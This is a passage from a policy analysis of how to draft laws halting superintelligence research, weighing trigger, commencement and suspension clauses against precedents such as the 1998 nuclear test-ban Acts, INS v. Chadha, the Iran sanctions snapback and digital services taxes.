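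Some drafters will want a more independent official than the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, but that carries a legal risk. Kavanaugh, concurring in the telephone case, wrote that giving such powers to agencies outside the President's control raises substantial constitutional questions, and the Court's later ruling on the Federal Trade Commission supports that concern. A panel of scientists could still advise. In the telephone case, a private company prepared the financial projections, and the Court approved because the company's advice was not binding and the agency kept the power to decide, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

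Congress might prefer to make the finding itself, but it can't do so by a vote of one chamber. In INS v. Chadha (1983), immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives had voted to reverse their decision. The Supreme Court held that an act that changes a person's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the President for signature or veto. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a veto by both houses together, so Congress can't use a concurrent resolution either, because both houses pass it but the President never receives it.

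A drafter is unlikely to persuade a court that a Senate vote is just another future event, like the French revocation, on which Congress may choose to start a law. The vote's only purpose would be to decide whether people at home were breaking the law. In Chadha, the Court removed the veto and left the rest of the statute in force. If a halt law let Congress end the ban by concurrent resolution, a court might likewise strike out that provision and keep the ban, even though the legislators who voted for the ban had never accepted it without that provision. The law should therefore state what happens to the ban if a court removes the condition.

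Congress can lawfully require a report and a delay, during which it may pass a joint resolution. The President can veto that resolution, so this is a weak check on a President who wants to make the finding. Roberts made this point about the emergency powers law in Learning Resources.

Emergencies declared under the same law lapse after a year unless the President continues them, yet dozens are still running, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. If the President can renew a finding about China's ban by signing a notice, he will probably do so every year without looking at it closely. Each renewal should therefore require the President to answer the checklist again.

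### What a court could do about a finding

If China enacts a ban that meets every item and the American government does nothing, whether anyone can sue depends first on which official the statute names. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that this Act does not cover the President, and judges are very reluctant to give a President direct orders. The duty to find that the condition is met is therefore easier to enforce if the statute assigns it to the Secretary of Commerce, although the President can still tell the Secretary what he wants.

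A deadline matters for the same reason, as the long delay under the marine mammal law suggests. A judge can easily tell that 90 days have passed, but would struggle to say at what point a two-year delay became unreasonable.

Even then, the court would normally order the Secretary to decide, without dictating the answer. The Secretary could refuse to certify and give reasons, which the court could examine more or less closely depending on the law's wording. Since the Japanese whaling case, the Supreme Court has ended its general practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so a judge today might decide independently what "equivalent" means. Judges would probably still defer to the Secretary on what is happening inside a Chinese laboratory.

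The plaintiff would also have to show a concrete injury of their own. A court would probably dismiss a suit by someone whose only complaint is a fear of superintelligence, because everyone else shares that fear. A company that had stopped its own research and was losing business to rivals might succeed. If the President did certify that the condition was met, AI companies could easily show an injury, because the certification would close down part of their business, and they could sue the same week. A certification would therefore be much easier to challenge in court than a failure to certify.

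A company suing over a certification would have its best chance if the official had exceeded the statute, for example by certifying on the basis of a promise when the law required an enacted text. Kavanaugh notes in Learning Resources that the Court has enforced the limits in narrowly written foreign affairs statutes. An argument that the finding was untrue would be harder to win, particularly if the President made the finding. In 1940 the Court refused to review the facts behind a presidential change in tariff rates, treating his judgment as if Congress had made it. Madison's finding about France would probably survive a lawsuit today if the statute required only his proclamation.

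The drafter can avoid some of this by specifying what happens if the official does nothing. The ban could start automatically if the Secretary misses the deadline. Macon's Bill is a loose precedent, since Britain's failure to respond within three months revived the bans without a second proclamation. Legislators who fear catastrophe from any superintelligence would welcome that default, but those who fear falling behind would object because a missed deadline could stop American laboratories when nobody had checked the Chinese law. The second group might accept a default that applies only after China's ban has been in force for six months and the Secretary has reported no breach.

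## Leaving the start date to a minister

A parliament can make a ban wait for other countries without writing a condition into it. In Britain, Canada and Australia, Acts often let the government choose the start date, so a minister who would rather wait for China can leave it unset. The closest precedents are the laws all three countries passed in 1998 to carry out the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is still not in force. British and Canadian ministers have never brought theirs into force. Australia's Act had the strictest condition of the three, yet Australia is the only one whose ban now applies.

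### How an Act gets its start date

A commencement order is a piece of secondary law that sets the day when an Act, or part of one, takes effect. In Britain a Secretary of State usually makes it, or the monarch does on ministers' advice. In Canada the cabinet makes it, and in Australia the Governor-General issues a proclamation on the government's advice.

The UK Government's *Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983 (Commencement) Order 1991* (1991), a typical example, has only one sentence apart from its title. It brings the Act into force on 2 October 1991, eight years after Parliament passed it. The Act implemented a convention on protecting nuclear material, which Britain did not ratify until September 1991.

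Parliament normally gets no vote on a commencement order and cannot require a minister to make one. Members can ask questions, hold a debate or have a committee demand reasons. They need another Act to force the minister to bring the law into force, and the government controls most of the time available for passing one.

When a minister decides the start date of a law, an industry that lost in Parliament can lobby the minister to delay it. After an inquiry into phone hacking by newspapers, Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. It would have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay the other side's legal costs in many cases, even when the publisher won. Newspapers campaigned against it. The section could have worked from 2016, when a regulator won approval, but ministers held a consultation and then decided not to bring it into force. Parliament repealed it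 in 2024, before it had ever applied. AI companies would have at least as much reason to lobby a Home Secretary who could decide when a halt law took effect.

### Three laws against nuclear tests

| Law | Who can start it, and when | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998 | A Secretary of State, on any day | Nothing in force |
| Canada, 1998 | The cabinet, on any day | Nothing in force |
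| Australia, 1998 text | The Governor-General, but not before the treaty is in force for Australia | Replaced in 2003 |
| Australia, 2003 text | The Governor-General for the ban, on any day; the treaty's entry into force for inspections | Ban in force, inspections waiting |

Section 1 of the UK's *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* would punish anyone who knowingly causes a nuclear explosion with up to life in prison. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 March 1998, and Britain ratified the nuclear test ban treaty less than three weeks later. Under section 15, the Act comes into force "on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint". In July 2026 the official legislation database still marked the Act "prospective", its label for provisions that have never come into force.

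Section 15 does not mention the treaty or any other country. A minister could have started the ban at any time since 1998, and the most likely reason none has is that the treaty is not in force. Egypt and Iran are among the countries still holding up the treaty, so their decisions have in practice helped keep a British criminal law from taking effect.

It is also easy to miss, years after an Act passes, that it is not in force. *Nuclear tests* (2015), a chapter in a handbook for parliamentarians, describes the British Act as one that "makes it a crime to cause a nuclear explosion", though the Act still had no start date seventeen years after its passage. A foreign official certifying whether Britain had banned something could make the same mistake, so a checklist for foreign laws should include the commencement order as well as the Act.

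Canada's official database is harder to misread. In the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), a notice above each section warns that it is not in force, including the section that gives the Act its name. The Act would also require anyone who sets off 300 tonnes or more of chemical explosives at once to report it within seven days, which would help monitors tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. That duty would be useful whether or not the treaty takes effect, but it is not in force either.

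Dormancy did little harm to the ban in Britain and Australia because other laws covered much of the same ground. A British Act of 2001 makes it a crime to cause a nuclear weapon explosion, but exempts anything a minister authorises. The 1998 Act has no such exemption for tests. The government could not be prosecuted under it, but the High Court could declare an official test unlawful. With that Act dormant, British law still lacks a ban on official tests, the part other nuclear powers would care about most. A halt law would have no older statute behind it, so while it lay dormant, laboratories could carry on with the work it was meant to stop.

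### How Australia got its ban started

As originally passed, section 2 of Australia's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Act 1998* let the government choose the start date, but that date could not be earlier than the day the treaty entered into force for Australia. This condition covered the whole Act, including the ban on explosions, the powers to run monitoring stations and the creation of an office to manage them.

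This was awkward because Australia was due to host 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. *Scope of the Annual Report*, from the 2000–01 report of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), explains that the regulator's head was running the test-ban office "on an informal basis" because the law that would create the post had not taken effect.

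Australia's *Non-Proliferation Legislation Amendment Act 2003* replaced the single condition with a table that gives each part of the Act its own start date. The government could now start the ban and the basic provisions on monitoring stations on any date it chose. Inspections by foreign officials and powers to enter private land for monitoring stations would start on the day the treaty entered into force for Australia.

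Two smaller rules in the 2003 Act are worth copying. If the government has not started the ban by the day the treaty enters into force, the ban starts on that day anyway, so ministers can start it earlier but not later. The Minister must also announce the treaty's start date in the official gazette. The notice only records the date, so failing to publish it would not delay the law.

Key provisions of Australia's test-ban Act took effect on 11 June 2004, according to ASNO's *Annual Report 2003-2004* (2004). The Australian Government (2005) told the United Nations in *Australia's report on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* that the Act implemented the test ban "ahead of its entry into force". The same report shows that, before those provisions took effect, a 1986 law on the South Pacific nuclear-free zone already punished testing a nuclear device with up to 20 years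 in prison.

The strictest condition was thus the one that was corrected. Perhaps Australia had more practical need of its Act than Britain or Canada had of theirs. But a condition in the text also gives people something to object to, and ASNO could report each year that the law stopped it from working properly. A British official with the same complaint would have been told that the minister could bring the Act into force at any time, but that power alone did not solve the problem.

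The Australian Government's database lists the Act as "In force", although under the 2003 table its inspection provisions cannot start until the treaty enters into force. A reader relying on the label alone would wrongly conclude that Australia can already use its powers to admit foreign inspectors.

### The date of Easter

Britain's oldest well-known example is the Easter Act 1928, which would fix Easter as the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April. It takes effect only when the government makes an order that both Houses of Parliament have approved in draft, and the government must first consider any opinion officially expressed by a church or other Christian body.

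That provision requires the government to consider the churches' views but gives no church a veto. Governments have nonetheless treated agreement among the churches as a condition for starting the Act. The churches have never agreed, and the Act is still not in force nearly a century after it passed. In 2016 the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, said he hoped for a common date for Easter within five to ten years.

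A halt law could easily include a similar phrase, such as a duty to "have regard to the position of other leading AI countries" before choosing a start date. The phrase sounds harmless, and ministers might even offer it as a concession to win votes. Any minister could then cite it to explain why the halt has not begun. If Parliament wants other countries to have a veto, it should name them and say what they must do. Otherwise it should leave the phrase out.

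### What a court will and will not order

The leading British case is R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Fire Brigades Union (1995). Since 1964 the government had compensated victims of violent crime under a non-statutory scheme, which based payments on what a civil court would have awarded. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 put that scheme into law, to start on a date chosen by the Home Secretary, but no Home Secretary set one.

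In December 1993 the government announced that it would not bring the provisions into force and would repeal them when it had the chance. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, instead used the government's non-statutory powers to set up a cheaper scheme that paid a fixed sum for each type of injury. Trade unions whose members were likely to claim took him to court.

All five judges in the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed that they could not order the minister to start the 1988 scheme. Parliament had left the date to him, and he might have good reasons for delay. But by three votes to two they ruled that he had acted unlawfully. His power to choose the date carried a continuing duty to consider whether the time had come, and he could not give up that duty by announcing that the scheme would never start. He also could not use other powers to set up a rival scheme that made the one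 in the Act pointless.

The dissenting judges thought this drew the courts into a dispute between Parliament and ministers. In their view, the provisions gave nobody any rights and did not limit the government's other powers until they came into force. The unions' victory did not last long, because Parliament passed a new Act later in 1995 that allowed payments at fixed rates.

Applied to a halt law, the ruling would do almost nothing to stop a government from delaying the start indefinitely, as long as it kept the decision under review. A Home Secretary who declared that the ban would never start unless China acted first might lose in court for refusing to consider the question further. One who said every year that the matter was under review, and that China's inaction weighed against starting, would probably win. The ruling might also stop a minister from using non-statutory powers to set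 up a permanent licensing scheme for the research that the Act was meant to prohibit once in force.

### Putting a limit on the wait

The simplest remedy is to start the Act after a fixed period, as clause 40 of ControlAI's draft does. Australian drafters often let ministers choose the date within a limit, which was six months in the *Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995*. Under the usual Australian wording, a law that the government has not started by the deadline starts automatically the next day. Both methods suit only legislators who already want an unconditional ban.

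Australia has another standard formula for laws that depend on a treaty. The provisions start on the day after Royal Assent or the day the treaty enters into force for Australia, whichever is later, and they "do not commence at all" if the treaty never enters into force. Ministers therefore don't decide the start date, and because the depositary announces when the treaty enters into force, no one in Australia has to judge whether a foreign law is good enough.

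If an Act's provisions fail only when a treaty "never" enters into force, there may be no date on which they fail. A treaty that has not entered into force for thirty years might still do so next year. The drafter has to set a date after which the Act either lapses or starts regardless of the treaty.

Since 2010, Canada has had a general law, the Statutes Repeal Act, for repealing old provisions that the government has never brought into force. Each year the justice minister must give Parliament a list of such provisions that received Royal Assent at least nine years before the end of the previous year. Those on the list are repealed on 31 December unless the government brings them into force, or either House votes to keep them, before then. Britain has no such law. The Australian Senate's rules only require ministers to provide a yearly list of unproclaimed provisions, with reasons for the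 delay and a timetable for starting them.

The Canadian rule is too slow for AI. A halt law that received Royal Assent in June 2027 would first appear on the list in early 2037 and would not be repealed until the end of that year. Even then, the rule may not force a real decision. Canada's test-ban Act has been old enough for repeal ever since the rule began, and the Senate has repeatedly voted to keep it, usually in a single motion with other dormant laws. This yearly vote attracts little notice, so it puts very little pressure on the government.

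A repeal rule also favors whoever wants the law gone, since they need only wait. Legislators who fear losing a race may accept that for a halt law, because an unanswered offer should not stay open forever. Those who fear superintelligence itself should want the opposite default, in which the ban starts unless somebody votes to delay it. A British clause on those lines, borrowing from Australia's 2003 table, might read:

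> "(1) Part 3 (registration and inspection of computing clusters) comes into force on the day on which this Act is passed.
>
> (2) Section 2 (prohibition) comes into force on the earlier of (a) any day that the Secretary of State appoints by order, and (b) the day on which an agreement prohibiting the development of superintelligence, to which the United States and China are parties, enters into force for the United Kingdom.
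>
> (3) If section 2 is not in force by 1 January 2030, it comes into force on that day unless the House of Commons has resolved to postpone it.
>
> (4) A resolution may postpone section 2 by no more than one year, and the House may pass a further resolution before that year ends."

Subsection (2) lets a minister start the ban early but lets nobody delay it once the treaty is in force. Under subsection (3), a government that wants to keep waiting for China has to say so in the Commons every year and win a vote. Under INS v. Chadha, an American statute could not give a vote of one chamber this effect.

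The clause has drawbacks. A government with a comfortable majority could postpone the ban every December, and the vote might become as routine as the one in the Canadian Senate. If a government lost the vote, or ran out of time for it, Britain would halt while the United States and China carried on. Companies would know the possible start date years ahead, and some would move their researchers abroad before then.

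Legislators who could not accept Britain halting alone should change subsection (3) so that section 2 is repealed on 1 January 2030 unless the Commons votes to keep it for another year. If other countries had not acted by then, the ban would lapse without anyone having to vote against it. Subsection (1) should stay the same in both versions, so that registration and inspection do not have to wait for the ban the way Australia's preparations once waited for the treaty.

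## Suspending a ban when another country breaks its own

After a country's ban takes effect, another country whose ban it depends on may break that ban. The United States included a suspension clause for this case in its 1992 law on nuclear tests. Foreign tests met the clause's condition in 1998, but the United States did not resume testing.

### A test ban that ended in 1998

In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. Members of Congress responded with a bill for a reciprocal pause and overcame opposition from President George H. W. Bush's administration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The resulting Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992 stopped tests for nine months and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested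 after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month. On a literal reading, the first Indian explosion ended the American ban, because the clause covers a test by any country and names no official to make a finding. It also provides no way for the ban to return. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) shows that in December 2025 Congress added the same words, with the same 1996 date, to another part of the federal code, although by then the exception had applied for 27 years.

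The United States has nevertheless not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992. Only the President could order a test, and presidents of both parties chose not to, including Trump in his first term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). They had little to gain from one, because the United States had already carried out 1,054 tests, and since 1993 its laboratories have checked the weapons with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up, because they have tested less and have weaker computer models. In 1998 the United States was also urging other governments to join the test-ban treaty, and it imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for testing.

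An AI halt would be much harder to sustain than the nuclear moratorium if the legal ban lapsed. A President could continue the nuclear moratorium by not ordering a test, but private companies do most advanced AI work, and they could restart without anyone's order, under pressure from investors and competitors. If an American halt law copied the 1992 wording, a forbidden training run in any country, however small its AI industry, would permanently release every American laboratory from the ban.

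### The instruction of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who heads the non-profit NTI, thought the phrase seemed to refer to Russia's recent tests of missiles and other delivery systems, because neither Russia nor China had carried out explosive tests since the 1990s. Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" (Fortune, 2025).

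In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, which China denied. In March he told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). As of October, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear tests. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

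The 1992 law did not require Trump to prove that China had tested, because India's tests had met its condition long before. The time needed to prepare a test constrained him more than the law did. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a test would take 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision, so a government that ordered one in anger would have at least two years to reconsider.

### Who may declare a breach

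India and Pakistan announced their tests, so nobody had to decide whether they had happened. Breaches that the accused country denies are harder, and governments built an unusual procedure for them into UN Security Council Resolution 2231. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran, subject to a snapback, which returns suspended measures without a fresh vote to restore them:

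1. Any state taking part in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.

2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.

3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days are over.

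The Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, because Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal to bring the sanctions back. A complaining state with a permanent seat can veto the continuation and so restore the sanctions. The resolution requires only that the complaining state believe there has been a violation, although the deal has its own process for settling disputes first.

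In August 2020, two years after Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that it could do so because the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and its president refused to start the procedure because there was no consensus. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

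Britain, France and Germany had a better claim to take part because they had never left. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. In September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*.

Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired that October. A year later they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor compliance, although eleven members voted for it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The Council's sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work. Britain says that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The snapback restored the rules without a vote,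 but the monitoring depended on ordinary votes, which Russia and China could block.

A halt law can avoid a repeat of the 2020 dispute by naming who may complain and stating whether a country loses that right when it abandons its own ban. It should also fund inspection permanently, so that enforcing a restored ban does not require a new appropriation.

### Iran's deadline for the other side

Iran's parliament used domestic law to respond to a breach of the 2015 nuclear deal by others. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, it passed a law ordering the country's atomic energy agency to enrich uranium to 20 percent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. The law also required the government to end the extra inspections Iran had accepted under the deal unless the other parties restored Iran's oil and banking trade within about two months.

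President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law, saying it would harm diplomacy, but his government carried it out. Enrichment to 20 percent began in January 2021. Joe Biden took office later that month, weeks before the deadline on inspections. The United States did not lift its sanctions in time, and Iran cut back inspections in February.

The deadline may have strengthened Iran's bargaining position, but it also committed a reluctant president to escalate just as a new American government was offering to talk. A suspension clause with a fixed date could likewise commit an American president to escalate when close to settling a dispute with China. Iran's example also shows that some effects of a suspension can't be reversed. Iran could again ship enriched uranium abroad and take centrifuges out of use, as it did under the 2015 deal, but its engineers would keep what they had since learned about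 running better centrifuges.

### The treaty rule

If the national bans carry out a treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs the response to a breach unless the treaty has its own rules. Article 60 applies only to a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two countries, a material breach by one allows the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

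Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one country commits a material breach of a treaty with more than two parties, the others may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A country specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The Convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for this last rule, and an AI halt would probably qualify, because one country's secret project would change the risk for every party.

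Before suspending a treaty over another country's breach, a government normally has to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and has to seek a settlement if the accused country objects. During the suspension, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires countries to refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Under an AI treaty, that could rule out finishing a superintelligence, though a government that suspended the treaty because it feared losing a race would probably read the duty more narrowly.

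An American statute might suspend its ban after a finding that China had broken its own. If the treaty still bound the United States, that suspension could breach the treaty. A suspension clause should therefore apply only when the treaty also permits suspension.

The United States used the remedy against Russia over the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. It first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. According to a note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the treaty's limits. A five-year dispute over a violation would be far too long for AI.

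The draft treaty that accompanies the book instead responds to a breach with inspections and enforcement. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council can order an inspection by majority vote, with no vetoes, and the country must give access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend further measures, up to military action. None of these remedies lets the other countries resume the work. Even a country that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

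### When the alarm is wrong

The accusation against China shows what an official might have to judge. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart on the day in question. Both were far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test, about 500 tonnes of TNT. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images either, but notes that a covert test would have involved great efforts at concealment.

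SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but argues that Germany should take the possibility of a violation seriously because Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. Inspectors could help settle the matter, but they have no right to visit the site until the treaty is in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States, which made the accusation, was also considering tests of its own. In his speech, DiNanno mentioned Trump's order immediately before he described the alleged Chinese tests, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

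Even a fairly good monitoring system can raise more false alarms than correct ones when cheating is rare. Suppose 5 percent of rival countries cheat in a given year, and monitoring catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest countries. In 1,000 yearly checks, monitors would flag 40 of the 50 cases of cheating and 95 of the 950 cases of compliance. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, would be correct.

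An automatic clause would be worse than that figure suggests, because the checks are repeated every year. If each year carried a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the ban would have about a 65 percent chance of ending within ten years even if the rival never cheated.

A second check helps a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and independent of it. Among the 135 flagged countries, it would flag 32 of the 40 cheats again and nine or ten of the 95 honest ones, so about 77 percent of the double alarms would be right. But requiring both alarms would catch 64 percent of cheats instead of 80. Two analysts who study the same satellite picture are not independent checks, because they can make the same mistake.

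The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. If 20 percent of rivals cheated, the first alarm would be right two times in three. Two officials can therefore reach opposite findings from the same evidence because one trusted China less before seeing it.

How sure an official should be of a breach before suspending a ban depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm from suspending the ban when the rival is honest, and M the harm from keeping it when the rival is cheating. Suspension makes sense when the probability of a breach is greater than F / (F + M). If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and a single alarm is not enough. If falling behind a cheating rival is three times as bad as restarting needlessly, the threshold is 25 percent, and the first alarm would justify suspension.

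That reasoning suits legislators who fear losing a race. For those who fear superintelligence itself, no probability is high enough to justify lifting the ban, though they might accept suspending lesser restrictions.

### Why an AI halt is hard to restore

A wrong decision matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests, because developers can do a lot of training during a short suspension. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete three runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each resulting model is a file that its owners can copy and keep after the ban returns.

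Most proposed limits apply to training and would not stop anyone from using an existing model. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more invasive measures. If the system could do AI research, it might also find methods that made up for a shortage of chips.

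Research during a suspension would also weaken the restored ban, even if nobody finished a large model. The computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three a year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. If that pace continued through a year's suspension, a run of 10²⁴ operations afterwards would achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ before. After a three-month suspension, it would achieve what took about 1.3 × 10²⁴. To be as effective as before, the restored ban would need a lower limit on computing, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

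Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If researchers made a discovery of that size while a ban was suspended, no one could withdraw it.

Some of this may overstate the danger of a very short suspension. After a halt of several years, companies would have lost researchers and put their chips to other uses, and they might need months to get back to the frontier. The danger is greatest in the first weeks or months of a ban, while the teams and plans for the next model are still in place.

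### Writing the suspension clause

An automatic trigger suits events that nobody can dispute, such as a listed country repealing its ban. If the country denies the breach, an official should decide, and should need two kinds of evidence, such as electricity records and an employee's testimony. The official can then ask the accused country to admit inspectors. A refusal is much easier to establish than a hidden training run, though a country that isn't cheating may still refuse in order to protect military secrets.

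The ban should stay in force while monitors investigate the alleged breach. A wait of thirty days, the period in Resolution 2231, would give the rival time to answer and the monitors time to check again, but it would also give a country that really is cheating another month to continue. If the American lead is only about six months, a legislator worried about the race may want a shorter wait. Inspectors probably could not arrange a visit and report on it in less than about two weeks.

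The suspension can be partial, like the relaxation in OpenAI's policy, and might raise only the limit on the size of training runs. The law should also forbid laboratories to publish the weights of models they train during the suspension, since they cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

The snapback is most useful for bringing the ban back. The suspended rules can return on a fixed date unless Congress passes a law to extend the suspension, whereas under the 1992 wording, the ban on testing would have stayed lifted until Congress acted.

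Matching laws could also make a false alarm come true. If the United States suspends its ban because of a false alarm about China, Chinese officials will correctly find that the American ban has stopped applying, and may suspend theirs. Russia already describes its restraint on nuclear tests in this way. According to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that Russia would have to take proportionate countermeasures if another country tested. Robert Floyd of the CTBTO warned of a "domino effect" in an interview with Kommersant. Each halt law should therefore not count a suspension made in response to its own as a breach, and the bans should return together.

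An American clause might read as follows, if section 2 is the ban on superintelligence and section 3 limits the size of training runs:

> "(1) If at least two independent kinds of evidence indicate that a listed country has materially breached its prohibition, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish a notice of suspected breach and ask that country to admit inspectors within 30 days.
>
> (2) If the country refuses, or inspection confirms the breach, the Secretary shall certify the breach, and the higher limit in Schedule 3 replaces the limit in section 3 for 90 days.
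>
> (3) Section 2 and the registration and inspection duties continue to apply, and no person may publish a model trained under the higher limit.
>
> (4) After 90 days the limit in section 3 applies again, unless Congress has extended the suspension by law.
>
> (5) A suspension by a listed country in response to a certification under this section is not a breach if it ends no later than the one under subsection (2)."

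Subsection (4) restores the old limit, even though the same amount of computing may by then be enough to train a more capable system. Congress could set a slightly lower limit for the restart in Schedule 3, but companies that had not used the suspension would then face a stricter limit than before.

Legislators who fear losing a race will have a stronger objection, which is that the clause never lifts section 2. If China were secretly building a superintelligence, American companies could train larger models for three months but could not build a superintelligence. Congress could still vote to repeal section 2, and Congress probably should make that decision, since joining a race to superintelligence would be very hard to reverse. But a vote could take weeks, and these legislators think the country would not have that long.

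## Using a domestic law to bring other countries to an agreement

Trigger and suspension clauses protect a country from what others do. Many supporters of a halt law also hope that if one country legislates first, others will follow. Governments have tried this with laws on taxing technology companies, copying computer chips and owning banks. The taxes did not produce the intended treaty. Other countries passed similar chip laws within a year, but the banking laws took a long time to spread.

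### Taxes meant to end with a treaty

A country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An American search company can therefore earn large sums from French advertisers and pay little French tax. A digital services tax gets around this by taxing the revenue a company earns from local users, regardless of its profit or where its offices are.

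European governments first tried to agree on a common EU tax, but Ireland, Sweden and Denmark objected. Several countries then passed their own taxes while talks continued at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They presented these taxes as temporary, but in different ways.

| Country | Revenue taxed from | Rate | What was to end the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | 3% | A political promise |
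| Austria | 2020 | 5%, on online advertising only | A political promise |
| Italy | 2020 | 3% | A repeal clause in the law |
| UK | 2020 | 2% | A political promise, plus a review by the end of 2025 |
| Spain | 2021 | 3% | A political promise |
| Canada | 2022, under a 2024 law | 3% | A political promise |

Only Italy's law repeals the tax once rules derived from international agreements on taxing the digital economy take effect. The British law required the Treasury to review the tax and report to Parliament, but a minister could comply by reporting that the tax should stay. In France, President Macron promised in August 2019 to withdraw the tax once an international one existed, but a later president could ignore that promise.

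The Italian clause is the firmest of these, but it does not specify what the agreement must contain. If a halt law ended when "international agreements on artificial intelligence" took effect, lawyers could argue that the AI incident channel between the United States and China was enough to end it. A halt law's repeal clause should therefore describe the prohibition that the agreement must include.

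Canada delayed its digital services tax while the talks continued. In 2021 the government announced that the tax would start in 2024 only if the treaty was not in force by then, so the trigger depended on other countries failing to act. The treaty missed the date, and Canada brought the tax into force in June 2024. In a statement reproduced in CSCB's *Canada rescinds digital services tax* (2025), the finance department said it had always preferred a multilateral agreement and described the tax as a way to fill the gap until there was one.

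### The treaty that did not arrive

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on the outline of a replacement, known as Pillar One. It covers multinational companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 percent of revenue. A quarter of the profit above that 10 percent would become taxable in the countries where their customers are, according to BDO's *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. If a company made €15 billion in profit on €50 billion in revenue, the first €5 billion would stay under the old rules, and its customers' countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the remaining €10 billion, or €2.5 billion.

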